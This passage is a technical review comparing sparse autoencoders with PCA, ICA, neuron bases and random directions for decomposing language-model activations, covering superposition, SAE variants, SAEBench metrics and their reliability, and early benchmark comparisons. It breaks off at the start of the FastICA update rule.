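# Simpler decompositions of neural network activations compared with sparse autoencoders

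## What it means to decompose activations, and how the result is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to decompose the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. At any point in the larger model, that state is a long list of numbers with no evident meaning. The SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person could name, such as legal terms or words beginning with "w". Learning the dictionary takes the most computation, because it commonly means running hundreds of millions of tokens of text through the language model. Older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis and clustering, can also split up the list with far less computation, and a researcher can even just look at the numbers one at a time. Researchers disagree about how much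 SAE training adds over these simpler decompositions, and part of the disagreement is about how to score them.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Many comparisons between SAEs and simpler methods use the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of the experiments, has 26 layers and a residual stream vector with 2,304 entries.

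Whether it is sensible to start by looking for a meaning in each entry depends on the place in the network, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explained in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In the feed-forward part of a layer, the network applies a nonlinear function to every coordinate separately. This makes those axes special and somewhat encourages features to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind, and the neuron basis is these coordinates used as they are. The residual stream has no such axes. If it is multiplied by any invertible matrix and the inverse is put into the weights that read from it, the model behaves exactly as before, even though the coordinates have changed.

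A feature is a property of the input that researchers assume the model represents, such as the text being in French. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so a direction that a method returns is at best an estimate of one. The definition of a feature is also loose. Elhage and colleagues use the working definition "a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron", and admit that this is slightly circular.

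Even in the feed-forward layers, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as sparse sums of directions that are not orthogonal to each other. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap between directions causes interference, so when one feature is active, a readout along an overlapping direction picks up a little of it too. If features are rare, two that overlap seldom occur together, and a nonlinearity can cut off the small false readings.

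Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions, and varied how rare the features were. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis might. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

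Those are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the result carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition either. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that if features at right angles to each other are rotated away from the neuron axes, each neuron mixes several features even though no features overlap. They therefore define superposition without reference to neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder, from some stated class of decoders, can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy.

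Which method works better depends largely on whether a layer's features are merely rotated or in superposition. If they are merely rotated, there are no more features than dimensions, and a method only has to find the right rotation, which takes little compute. If they are in superposition, no method that returns n directions or fewer can list them all, and reading them also requires a nonlinear function. Shi and colleagues give the smallest case, two sparse features stored in one dimension. Every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a readout with one simple nonlinearity explains nearly all of it once the features are rare enough.

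### One form for every method

All the methods fit one equation:

x ≈ b + Dz

Here x is an activation with n entries and b is a fixed offset. The matrix D is the dictionary, and each of its m columns is an atom, a direction used to rebuild activations. The vector z holds one coefficient per atom and changes from activation to activation. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is overcomplete, and m/n is its expansion factor. L0 is the number of non-zero entries in z, usually averaged over many activations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) sets up the SAE the same way, with different letters.

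The equation holds exactly for any data if b is zero, D is the identity matrix and z equals x. A method is therefore defined by the constraints it adds to the equation.

| Method | Dictionary D | Coefficients z |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | at most n orthogonal unit columns, in order of the variance they capture | projections of x − b, of either sign, nearly all non-zero |
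| Independent component analysis (ICA) | at most n columns, in general not orthogonal | as statistically independent of one another as possible, of either sign |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | no negative entries | no negative entries |
| k-means clustering | cluster centres | one-hot: a single 1 and zeros elsewhere |
| Neurons | the identity matrix | x itself |
| Random directions | columns drawn at random and never fitted | projections, or any other reading rule the experimenter adds |
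| Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA) | activations stored from the data | few non-zero, found by matching pursuit |
| SAE | learned unit columns, usually many more than n | non-negative, few non-zero, from a learned encoder |

The columns in PCA and ICA are called components. Matching pursuit, in the ITDA row, is a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the atom best correlated with the still unexplained part of x. The offset is the mean activation for PCA, a learned vector for the SAE, and zero for neurons, k-means and plain NMF.

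PCA and k-means can both be described naturally as dictionaries, like SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, ran PCA through the same code as their SAEs. They treated every component as a unit of the dictionary, with the PCA matrix as encoder, its transpose as decoder and the mean as bias. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, observe that k-means is ordinary sparse coding with a single active atom.

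Each row of the table combines two choices, how to get D and how to use it to compute z for a new activation. Random directions avoid the work of learning D, and neurons avoid the work of both learning D and computing z. Sparse coding, an older method related to the SAE, learns D and then solves a small optimization problem for each x, choosing the z that minimizes ‖x − Dz‖² plus a penalty on the size of its entries. An SAE also learns D, but replaces the optimization with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity. Training can therefore add both a fitted dictionary and a fitted method for computing z, which an experimenter can vary separately.

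### The SAE's encoder, decoder and loss

The standard SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder,

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Dz

and training adjusts W, c, D and b to make the following loss small on average over a large set of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces every negative number in its input, the pre-activation, with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the entries of z times a constant λ, and it pushes these entries towards zero. Penalizing L0, the number of nonzero entries, would be preferable, but a count has no useful gradient. A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its row of W, its entry in z and its column of D. The columns of D must keep unit length during training, since the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction,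 by shrinking z and stretching D by the same factor. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used an early version that also made W the transpose of D.

The L1 penalty has a known side effect. Take a one-latent SAE that has to rebuild the number 1, with λ = 1. Its loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 1/2. The latent detects what it should and reports half the strength. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their co-authors call this shrinkage, and most later designs try to get rid of it by changing how the encoder decides which latents stay on:

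- ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation and leaves the L1 penalty to make positive ones rare.
- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations for each activation and needs no penalty, which, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), gives better reconstruction than ReLU at the same L0.
- BatchTopK keeps the N × k largest values across a batch of N activations, so that one token may use more latents than another, and switches to a fixed threshold after training, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes.
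- JumpReLU sets to zero anything below a learned positive threshold and passes the rest through unchanged, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it on L0 directly with approximate gradients.

These designs stay close to the common form. For example, *Priors in Time* (2025) expresses BatchTopK as plain least squares on x − Dz, with the conditions that the TopK rule picks the codes and that the codes have K non-zero entries on average.

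The usual motivation for this approach is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that activations are sparse sums of overlapping directions. If that is true, a sparse overcomplete dictionary is the right thing to look for. But Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their co-authors note that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if some of the model's computation had quite a different structure.

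### Three vectors in the plane

A case small enough to work out by hand makes the differences between methods easier to see. Let the true features be three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

On every input, one or two of the three features are active, always at strength 1. Their vectors sum to zero, so f₁ + f₂ = −f₃, and likewise for the other two pairs. The data therefore consist of six points, f₁, f₂, f₃, −f₁, −f₂ and −f₃, which are the corners of a regular hexagon. We assume all six are equally common. Three features in two dimensions is about the smallest case of superposition, and Elhage and colleagues found triangles among the arrangements in their trained toy networks.

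If the three features are the atoms and b is zero, the codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give f₁, f₂ and f₃. The code (1, 1, 0) gives f₁ + f₂ = −f₃, and similarly (1, 0, 1) gives −f₂ and (0, 1, 1) gives −f₁. Three atoms, with at most two active at a time, therefore reconstruct all six points exactly.

They are also the only codes for their points that have no negative coefficients and at least one zero. Since f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0, adding the same number to all three coefficients does not change the rebuilt point, so every point has infinitely many codes. The two restrictions force the smallest coefficient to be exactly zero, which fixes the number to add and leaves one code. The argument for sparsity rests on this, because without the restrictions the true code cannot be identified from the data.

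An SAE's encoder may be unable to compute the right code even when that code exists. To be correct, the first latent must output 1 at f₁, at f₁ + f₂ and at f₁ + f₃. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the pre-activation must equal 1 at all three points. The pre-activation is the dot product of a weight vector with x, plus a constant, so the weight vector must have zero dot product with both f₂ and f₃. In the plane, only the zero vector meets both conditions. A latent with zero weights outputs 1 everywhere, even when f₁ is absent. TopK and JumpReLU fail for the same reason, because they also leave the pre-activations they keep unchanged.

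The encoder can get either the latents or the reconstruction right at all six points, but not both, and λ determines which one training favors. With the atoms themselves as encoder rows and no biases, it gets the single points exactly right. At −f₃, however, the pre-activations are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the correct two latents activate at half strength and the rebuilt vector is half as long as it should be. Scaling the encoder rows to 2/3 and giving each latent a bias of 2/3 rebuilds all six points perfectly, but f₁ then gets the code (4/3, 1/3, 1/3), with every latent active.

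O'Neill and colleagues prove in general that a one-layer encoder must miss some sparse codes when the codes have two or more active entries and are projected into fewer dimensions than they have entries, even under conditions where an ideal solver could recover them. They illustrate this with three sources, at most two of them active, in two dimensions. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap. It comes from the simplicity of the one-layer encoder, so a better dictionary would not remove it.

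### Scores for reconstruction

Real activations come with no known features to check against, so researchers use substitute measures. The standard collection is SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and scored them on eight metrics. Most of these metrics can be applied to any method that supplies a D, a z and a reconstruction. It is unclear whether the scores detect learning, because Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got scores close to those of fully trained SAEs from SAEs with parts held at or near random values.

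Measurement noise also affects the scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each SAEBench evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on the same SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He used the spread to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. This threshold varies widely between metrics, and it applies to comparisons between an SAE and a simpler method as much as to those between two SAEs.

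Explained variance is the simplest score:

explained variance = 1 − mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. In the hexagon every point lies at distance 1 from the mean, so the denominator is 1. The encoder without biases makes no error on three points and a squared error of 1/4 on the other three, which comes to 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, at an average L0 of 1.5. A high value would show that the decomposition has kept most of what is in the activation. It means nothing without L0 beside it, because PCA with all its components scores a perfect 1 with nearly every coefficient in use. Low L0 is no guarantee either. Karvonen and colleagues remark that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per token could in theory reconstruct perfectly and still give no insight into the model. How to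 match such budgets fairly between methods is a problem of its own.

Large variance is not the same as importance to the model, and the cross-entropy loss score (SAEBench calls it loss recovered) tries to measure the latter. The experimenter lets the language model run, replaces the activation x at one layer with x̂, and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. Write H(x) for the model's average prediction loss when left alone, H(x̂) for its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H(0) for its loss with the activation set to zero. Then

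loss score = (H(0) − H(x̂)) / (H(0) − H(x))

A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as it did with the original activation, which would show that the decomposition has kept the part of the activation that the model uses. But the score can be close to 1 even when the reconstruction makes the model much worse, because setting a whole layer's activation to zero can raise the loss so much that the denominator becomes very large. Suppose the loss is 2.5 with the original activation, 2.8 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros. The score is then 7.2/7.5 = 0.96, although a rise in loss from 2.5 to 2.8 is a serious drop in quality for a language model.

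### Scores for meaning

Automated interpretability scoring evaluates one latent at a time. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes a short description of it. Then a language model, given only that description, predicts where the latent will fire in other text. If the score worked as intended, a high value would show that a person could learn what the latent responds to from a short description.

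Two versions of this score are in use, and their numbers are not comparable. Cunningham and colleagues used the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths. One of their latents, described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", scored 0.55, and another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11. SAEBench has the judge pick which of 14 passages activate the latent, and the score reflects the accuracy of the picks. Ten of the passages are random, two are the strongest examples, and two come from the rest of the range. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 10 of the 14, or 71%, provided the latent doesn't activate on the random passages. The 0.84 that Chanin measured on his test SAE is therefore less impressive than it would be if the baseline were zero. The noise threshold is small, at 0.016.

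Methods with dense, signed coefficients need an extra convention before this test can be applied to them, because a PCA component is never inactive. For random directions and raw residual-stream coordinates, Cunningham and colleagues set all negative values to zero, which is reasonable but affects the score.

Sparse probing starts with a known concept and looks for latents that match it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. For a labelled concept, such as the language of a text or the profession in a biography, the experimenter compares each latent's average value on positive and negative examples, keeps the k latents with the largest difference, and trains a logistic regression on those alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. High accuracy with k = 1 would show that the decomposition has a separate latent for the concept. SAEBench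 has 35 such tasks from five datasets. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes the classifier more carefully.

Sparse probing did better than most metrics in Chanin's audit. He trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features. On tasks whose concepts the SAEs had room to represent at least in part, the probing score had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely the atoms matched the true directions. But the score saturates. At k = 16, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 0.99 on the single-feature tasks, while the match between atoms and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On the real SAE, the threshold at k = 1 is 0.035 for the original version of sparse probing and only 0.004 for sae-probes.

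### Scores for intervention

A latent can match a description or support a good probe even if the model doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength. The claim that a feature is present in the activations ranks near the bottom, and the claim that it plays a role in the model's computation ranks at the top. The higher-ranked claims require intervening to see what changes.

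RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) is the SAEBench test that does this on the model's own output. For example, the model places Paris in France and gives French as the language spoken there. The experimenter computes the codes for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies the values of some latents from Tokyo's code into Paris's code, decodes the result and puts it back into the residual stream. If the decomposition separates the two facts, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score is the average of cause, which measures how often the intended attribute changes, and isolation, which measures how well the other attributes stay the same. A high score would show that separate latents carry separate facts and that the model uses them.

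The RAVEL score depends partly on a learned mask, trained on 7,000 labelled examples, that chooses which latents to copy. A supervised method that is free to choose its own directions reaches 0.87, which Karvonen and colleagues treat as the practical ceiling. The combined score is very stable, so a gap of 0.004 is enough to count as a difference, but the cause score alone needs a gap of 0.075.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) also intervenes, but it measures the damage on probes and never runs the language model again. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced it. Take a dataset with several classes, for example biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and train one probe per class. For each class i, find the latents that matter most to its probe and set them to zero. With Aⱼ for the accuracy of probe j before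 this, and Aᵢⱼ for its accuracy after the latents of class i are gone,

TPP = mean over i of (Aᵢ − Aᵢᵢ) − mean over i ≠ j of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)

which is the damage to the intended class minus the damage to all the others. (SAEBench prints the differences the other way round, which would make a successful ablation negative, but the scores it reports are positive.) A high value would show that a small set of latents holds the whole of a concept and little else. Spurious correlation removal (SCR), from the same 2024 paper, is a close relative. It starts from a probe that has learned to confuse profession with gender, zeroes the latents for gender, and reports what fraction of the possible improvement in accuracy this achieves. The remaining two SAEBench metrics are narrower. Feature absorption measures how often a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, fails to fire because more specific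 latents have taken over its work, and the unlearning test checks whether suppressing some latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares the rest.

TPP does badly in Chanin's audit. With 50 latents set to zero, his test SAE scored 0.094, but two such scores have to differ by 0.083, nearly as much as the score itself, before the gap is reliable. With 500 latents set to zero, the score falls as an SAE trains. On synthetic data with 10 latents removed, the score's correlation with how well the atoms matched the true directions was −0.03. SCR does little better, ranking a perfect decomposition, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics, and a claim that an SAE beats or loses to a simpler method should carry little weight if it rests on either alone.

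## Principal component analysis and the first published comparison

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. It is the simplest method that fits a dictionary to data, and papers on SAEs often use it as a baseline. In the first published comparison, from 2023, SAE latents outperformed PCA components by a wide margin in the early layers of a small model but only slightly in the last layer.

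### The algorithm and its guarantee

PCA starts from N activations with n entries each and takes four steps:

1. Compute the mean activation x̄ and subtract it from every activation.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/N) Σ (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ, which has n rows and n columns.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the unit vectors u for which Cu = μu. There are n of them at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue μ is the variance of the data along u.
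4. Keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U.

A new activation then has the coefficients z = Uᵀ(x − x̄) and the reconstruction x̂ = x̄ + Uz. The explained variance is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all n. For Gemma-2-2B, C has about 5.3 million entries, and computing it requires only one pass through the data. PCA has no learning rate or sparsity penalty to choose.

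No linear map of rank k, meaning one that passes the activation through only k numbers, has a lower squared error than PCA. For a given k-dimensional subspace, the error is smallest when the map projects onto the subspace at right angles, and it then equals the total variance minus the variance inside the subspace. The variance inside is a weighted sum of the eigenvalues of C, where each weight lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to k. PCA maximizes this sum by giving weight 1 to the k largest eigenvalues and 0 to the others.

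An autoencoder with a linear encoder and a linear decoder therefore cannot beat PCA. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) cites Baldi and Hornik (1989) for this result. An SAE can beat PCA at the same number of coefficients only because its encoder is nonlinear, which lets it use a different set of k atoms for each activation, while PCA uses the same k directions for all of them.

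### Why low error does not make a component meaningful

The guarantee applies to the subspace, so it holds for any axes within it. If R is any k × k rotation, then (UR)(UR)ᵀ = UUᵀ, so the rotated components give exactly the same reconstructions. PCA chooses particular axes by also requiring that they be at right angles and that each capture as much of the remaining variance as possible, but neither requirement has much to do with meaning.

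Principal components are orthogonal, so they cannot line up with all of the model's features if those features overlap, as the superposition hypothesis holds. Ordering the components by variance also works against rare features. A feature that has strength 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 on the rest has variance p(1 − p). For a feature present on one token in 10,000, that is about 0.0001. For a feature present on half of all tokens, it is 0.25, about 2,500 times as much. The leading components will therefore mostly reflect common or large features, even if a researcher cares more about the rare ones.

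When eigenvalues are equal, these two rules do not determine the axes. For example, the six points of the hexagon from the previous section have mean zero and covariance C = ½I, so the variance is 1/2 in every direction and every unit vector is an eigenvector. Sampling noise or rounding determines which axes PCA returns, but one component explains 50% of the variance whichever axes they are.

Suppose the first axis happens to fall on f₁. Its coefficient is 1 when f₁ occurs alone, 1/2 when f₁ occurs with another feature, and negative otherwise, so its sign at least shows whether f₁ is present. The second axis must then be vertical. Its coefficient is positive for f₂, negative and equally large for f₃, and zero when both occur, so it matches neither feature. The two components still reconstruct all six points perfectly, compared with 87.5% for the SAE encoder without biases.

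In real language models, a few enormous values can also dominate the first component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the residual stream at the middle layer of ten models and found that the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. This is due to a known behavior of transformers, in which early feed-forward layers write very large values into a few coordinates at a few token positions. Later layers then attend to these tokens, mostly regardless of the input. In GPT-2, only 1.4% of tokens have such large activations, yet the first component explains 97% of the variance. Leaving out the first position of each text lowers the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

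Explained variance is also a poor score for comparing methods when the first component holds most of the variance. On GPT-2, PCA with a single component would explain 97% of it. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. A fair comparison on such a model has to exclude the first component from the score.

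### The comparison by Cunningham and colleagues

In their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used automated interpretability scores rather than measuring reconstruction. They worked on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model from the research group EleutherAI with a 512-dimensional residual stream. Their SAEs had an expansion factor of 2, which gave 1,024 latents per layer. Each training run used 5 to 50 million activations and took less than an hour on a single GPU.

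The scoring followed a procedure that OpenAI had developed for neurons. For each direction, the researchers computed activations on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens and rescaled them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They took the 20 fragments with the highest activations and gave five of them to GPT-4, which wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five of them highly activating and five random. Each score is a correlation over these 640 tokens. (GPT-3.5 did the predicting because the method needs the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4.)

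The baselines were PCA, independent component analysis (ICA), random directions and the default basis (the raw coordinates of the residual stream). Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions per method and published the average scores as a chart. The first five latents of the layer 1 SAE averaged 0.31. Overall, the SAE latents scored far higher than the baselines. ICA was the best baseline, and the default basis scored no better than random directions.

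The SAE's lead shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4, the second-to-last, it was about level with ICA, and in the final layer it showed minimal improvement over the baselines. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that the scoring may underrate late features. These features are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, but GPT-4 saw only the input text. They did find a last-layer latent with a clear function, promoting closing parentheses, but one example doesn't show how common such latents are.

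### How fair the comparison was

PCA got as much data as the SAEs, but ICA got only about 4 million residual-stream activations because it converged slowly. In the comments on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* (2023), the forum post announcing the paper, a team member said that they had found no working GPU version of ICA, and that ICA had 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders. He doubted that more data would help much, since ICA cannot return more components than dimensions, but said it might beat their baseline. The SAE's lead over ICA is therefore less secure than its lead over PCA. *ICA Lens* (2026) has since revisited ICA on three language models.

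The methods also differed in how activations were read from each direction. Negative values were set to zero for random directions and the default basis, so if a direction had one meaning at its positive end and another at its negative end, only the first counted. It is hard to say which methods this favored, because a direction with one end is also easier to describe. SAE latents had a further advantage in their learned bias, which in practice was always negative and kept a latent inactive unless its input was well above zero. A PCA direction, by contrast, was active for every input on one side of a plane through the origin.

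Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap. They limited PCA and ICA to K active directions per token, with K equal to the average number of active latents in an SAE with an expansion factor of 1. The limit closed no more than a small fraction of the gap. An earlier post from the same project, *Autointerp Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023), reports the reverse test on a feed-forward layer. SAE directions still beat neurons and random directions after the researchers removed the bias, and adding a similar bias to random directions did not noticeably help. But without the bias, the SAE directions were nearly useless for predicting activations on random text. So the learned directions account for much of the advantage, and the bias matters for some uses.

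That earlier post scored the first 40 to 150 directions of each dictionary, which for PCA are the ones with the most variance. About the first 30 of PCA's 2,048 components tended to be highly interpretable, and the later ones were no more interpretable than neurons. If anything, then, scoring only the first directions made PCA look more interpretable than it is overall.

An explanation can score well without predicting anything about individual tokens. Some residual-stream coordinates stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers, so the explanation "numeric values" is enough to distinguish the highly activating fragments from the random ones and produce a good correlation. In the earlier post, this brought the default basis level with the SAE in layer 2 when both kinds of fragment were scored together, although the SAE led when each kind was scored separately. In the paper,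 Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring with random fragments only. Scores fell, but the SAE still led consistently, especially in the early layers.

Two smaller results in the paper's appendix help explain why PCA scored lower than SAEs. SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions had similarly high interpretability scores, so the lead over PCA did not come from overcompleteness. The more likely reasons are that SAE codes are sparse and SAE directions need not be orthogonal. The appendix also reports a correlation of only 0.02 between the variance of a latent's activations and its interpretability score. Measures of how lopsided or heavy-tailed the activations were had stronger but still weak correlations of around 0.2. PCA ranks directions by variance, but at least among SAE latents, variance barely predicted which ones a language model could describe.

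Cunningham and colleagues also compared SAEs with PCA by intervention, at layer 12 of the larger Pythia-410M. They used indirect object identification, where a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". They ran the model on a corrupted version of the prompt, restored the original values of selected latents, and measured how close the output came to that of the uncorrupted run. SAEs trained with a stronger sparsity penalty needed far fewer latents to carry the relevant information, but they left a larger difference in the output because their reconstructions were worse. PCA can remove this difference entirely, since its full set of components rebuilds the activation exactly. An SAE is therefore better here for finding a small set of responsible directions, while PCA is better if the output has to match in full.

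All of the interpretability scores come from one 70-million-parameter model, which was small even for 2023. They support the claim that SAE directions were easier to describe than PCA components in that model's early layers, and the controls make it unlikely that data or thresholds alone produced the gap. The comparison did not include SAEs with random or frozen parts, which later proved to be a much stronger baseline.

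### PCA as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

In later work, PCA's performance depends heavily on how many components it may use. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues fitted PCA on 200 million activations but kept every component, so their baseline can't be used to compare PCA with sparse autoencoders when both are limited to, say, 64 coefficients.

Delisle and Tan ran that comparison on nine models. One version of PCA used the same 64 leading components for every token. An adaptive version chose 64 components for each token, which gives PCA some of the SAE's flexibility without further training. The comparison used TopK SAEs with four times as many latents as dimensions. For five of the models, the table shows the share of variance outside the first component that each method left unexplained.

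| Model | PCA, leading 64 | PCA, adaptive 64 | SAE, 64 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |

The SAE won on all nine models. Across them, adaptive selection closed between 23% and 57% of the gap between ordinary PCA and the SAE. A good part of the SAE's advantage over ordinary PCA therefore comes from being able to choose directions per token, and a paper that tests only the leading components will overstate what the learned dictionary adds. The rest of the gap is still large, particularly in the bigger models. (Counting coefficients also ignores the cost of recording which 64 are in use, which is higher for a larger dictionary.)

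Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, got the same ranking on quite different data: vectors of 64 or 128 numbers, each summarizing a year of satellite images for one 10-metre pixel of land. At matched sparsity, their SAEs reconstructed the vectors better than PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorization. The main comparison used PCA's leading components, the weaker of the two versions above.

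PCA can be more accurate than an SAE if it uses different axes in different regions of the space. An SAE is piecewise affine, meaning that it acts as one linear map plus an offset on all activations that turn on the same latents. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) derive the piecewise affine autoencoder with the lowest loss when each non-zero coefficient adds a fixed penalty λ. It splits the data into clusters and runs a separate PCA in each, keeping the components whose variance is greater than λ. On 100 points in the plane drawn from three clusters, a TopK SAE had a lower error than clustering alone but a higher error than clustering with one principal component per cluster.

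The drawback of this accuracy is that the codes no longer share a meaning across clusters, so the third coefficient in one cluster is unrelated to the third coefficient in another. An SAE uses one dictionary everywhere, so an atom can keep its meaning across regions. Budd and colleagues describe the lower accuracy of SAEs as the tradeoff for this shared meaning.

In some scientific models, PCA mixes properties together. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), separate SAE latents tracked clean and auxiliary detector activity, while the tenth principal component combined the two. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) reports that steering a fluid-dynamics model worked substantially better with SAE latents than with PCA components. Its explanation is that each component is a dense combination of all 128 dimensions,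 so changing one also disturbs unrelated parts of the flow. This is plausible, but SAE atoms are usually dense vectors too. The more relevant difference may be that SAE codes are sparse, meaning most latents are off at any given point.

### Where PCA is still useful

PCA may currently be most useful as a preparation step for SAEs. Delisle and Tan remove the first component from each activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error outside the first component by 33.9% and the model's added prediction loss by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. An SAE with 63 latents plus the component kept 99.4% of the improvement in reconstruction, so the gain is not simply due to the extra coefficient. In the other models, the error fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%.

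The more general benefit was stability across random seeds. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared in an SAE trained from a different seed. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% reappeared before the change, and between 73% and 99.5% after it. A standard TopK SAE can rebuild the dominant component from many different combinations of latents, so different training runs produce different combinations.

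A related step, PCA whitening, rescales the components to have roughly equal variance, so that a few large ones no longer dominate the training loss. On Qwen-2.5-7B, with each method limited to 64 coefficients, whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39.4%, slightly more than the 37.6% reduction from removing that component. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, so it is a worse choice if the reconstruction has to go back into the model.

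PCA is also a quick way to look at data. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses the first two components of Gemma 3 4B's activations only for plots. Its author also checked one layer for a correlation between the first component and the length of the activation vector, then repeated the PCA with all vectors scaled to length 1. Both checks are worth doing before interpreting such a plot, because a few huge values often determine the first component.

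## Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is as far from Gaussian (a bell curve) as possible, whereas PCA ranks directions by variance. In the 2023 comparison, ICA was the best baseline but still did clearly worse than SAEs in the early layers. Sida Liu and Feijiang Han argue in *ICA Lens* that this gap was partly due to the software, and that a repaired version can compete with public SAEs on some tests.

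### Centring, whitening and rotation

ICA takes three steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation x̄ from every activation, as in PCA.
2. Whiten the result, which means multiplying it by a matrix K so that z = K(x − x̄) has variance 1 in every direction. One way is to project onto the principal components and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.
3. Find the rotation W that makes the coordinates of s = Wz as non-Gaussian as possible.

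Whitened data have the same covariance however we rotate them, so variance cannot guide the third step. FastICA, the usual algorithm, relies on the function G(u) = log cosh u. For a Gaussian coordinate with variance 1, the average of G is about 0.375, and FastICA looks for coordinates whose average is far from that value. For example, a coordinate that is 0 on 99% of tokens and 10 or −10 on the rest also has variance 1, but its average is only 0.09. (Liu and Han write the objective as maximizing the average of G. Since sparse coordinates fall below the Gaussian value, the distance from that value is what matters.)

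FastICA updates each row w of W by the rule

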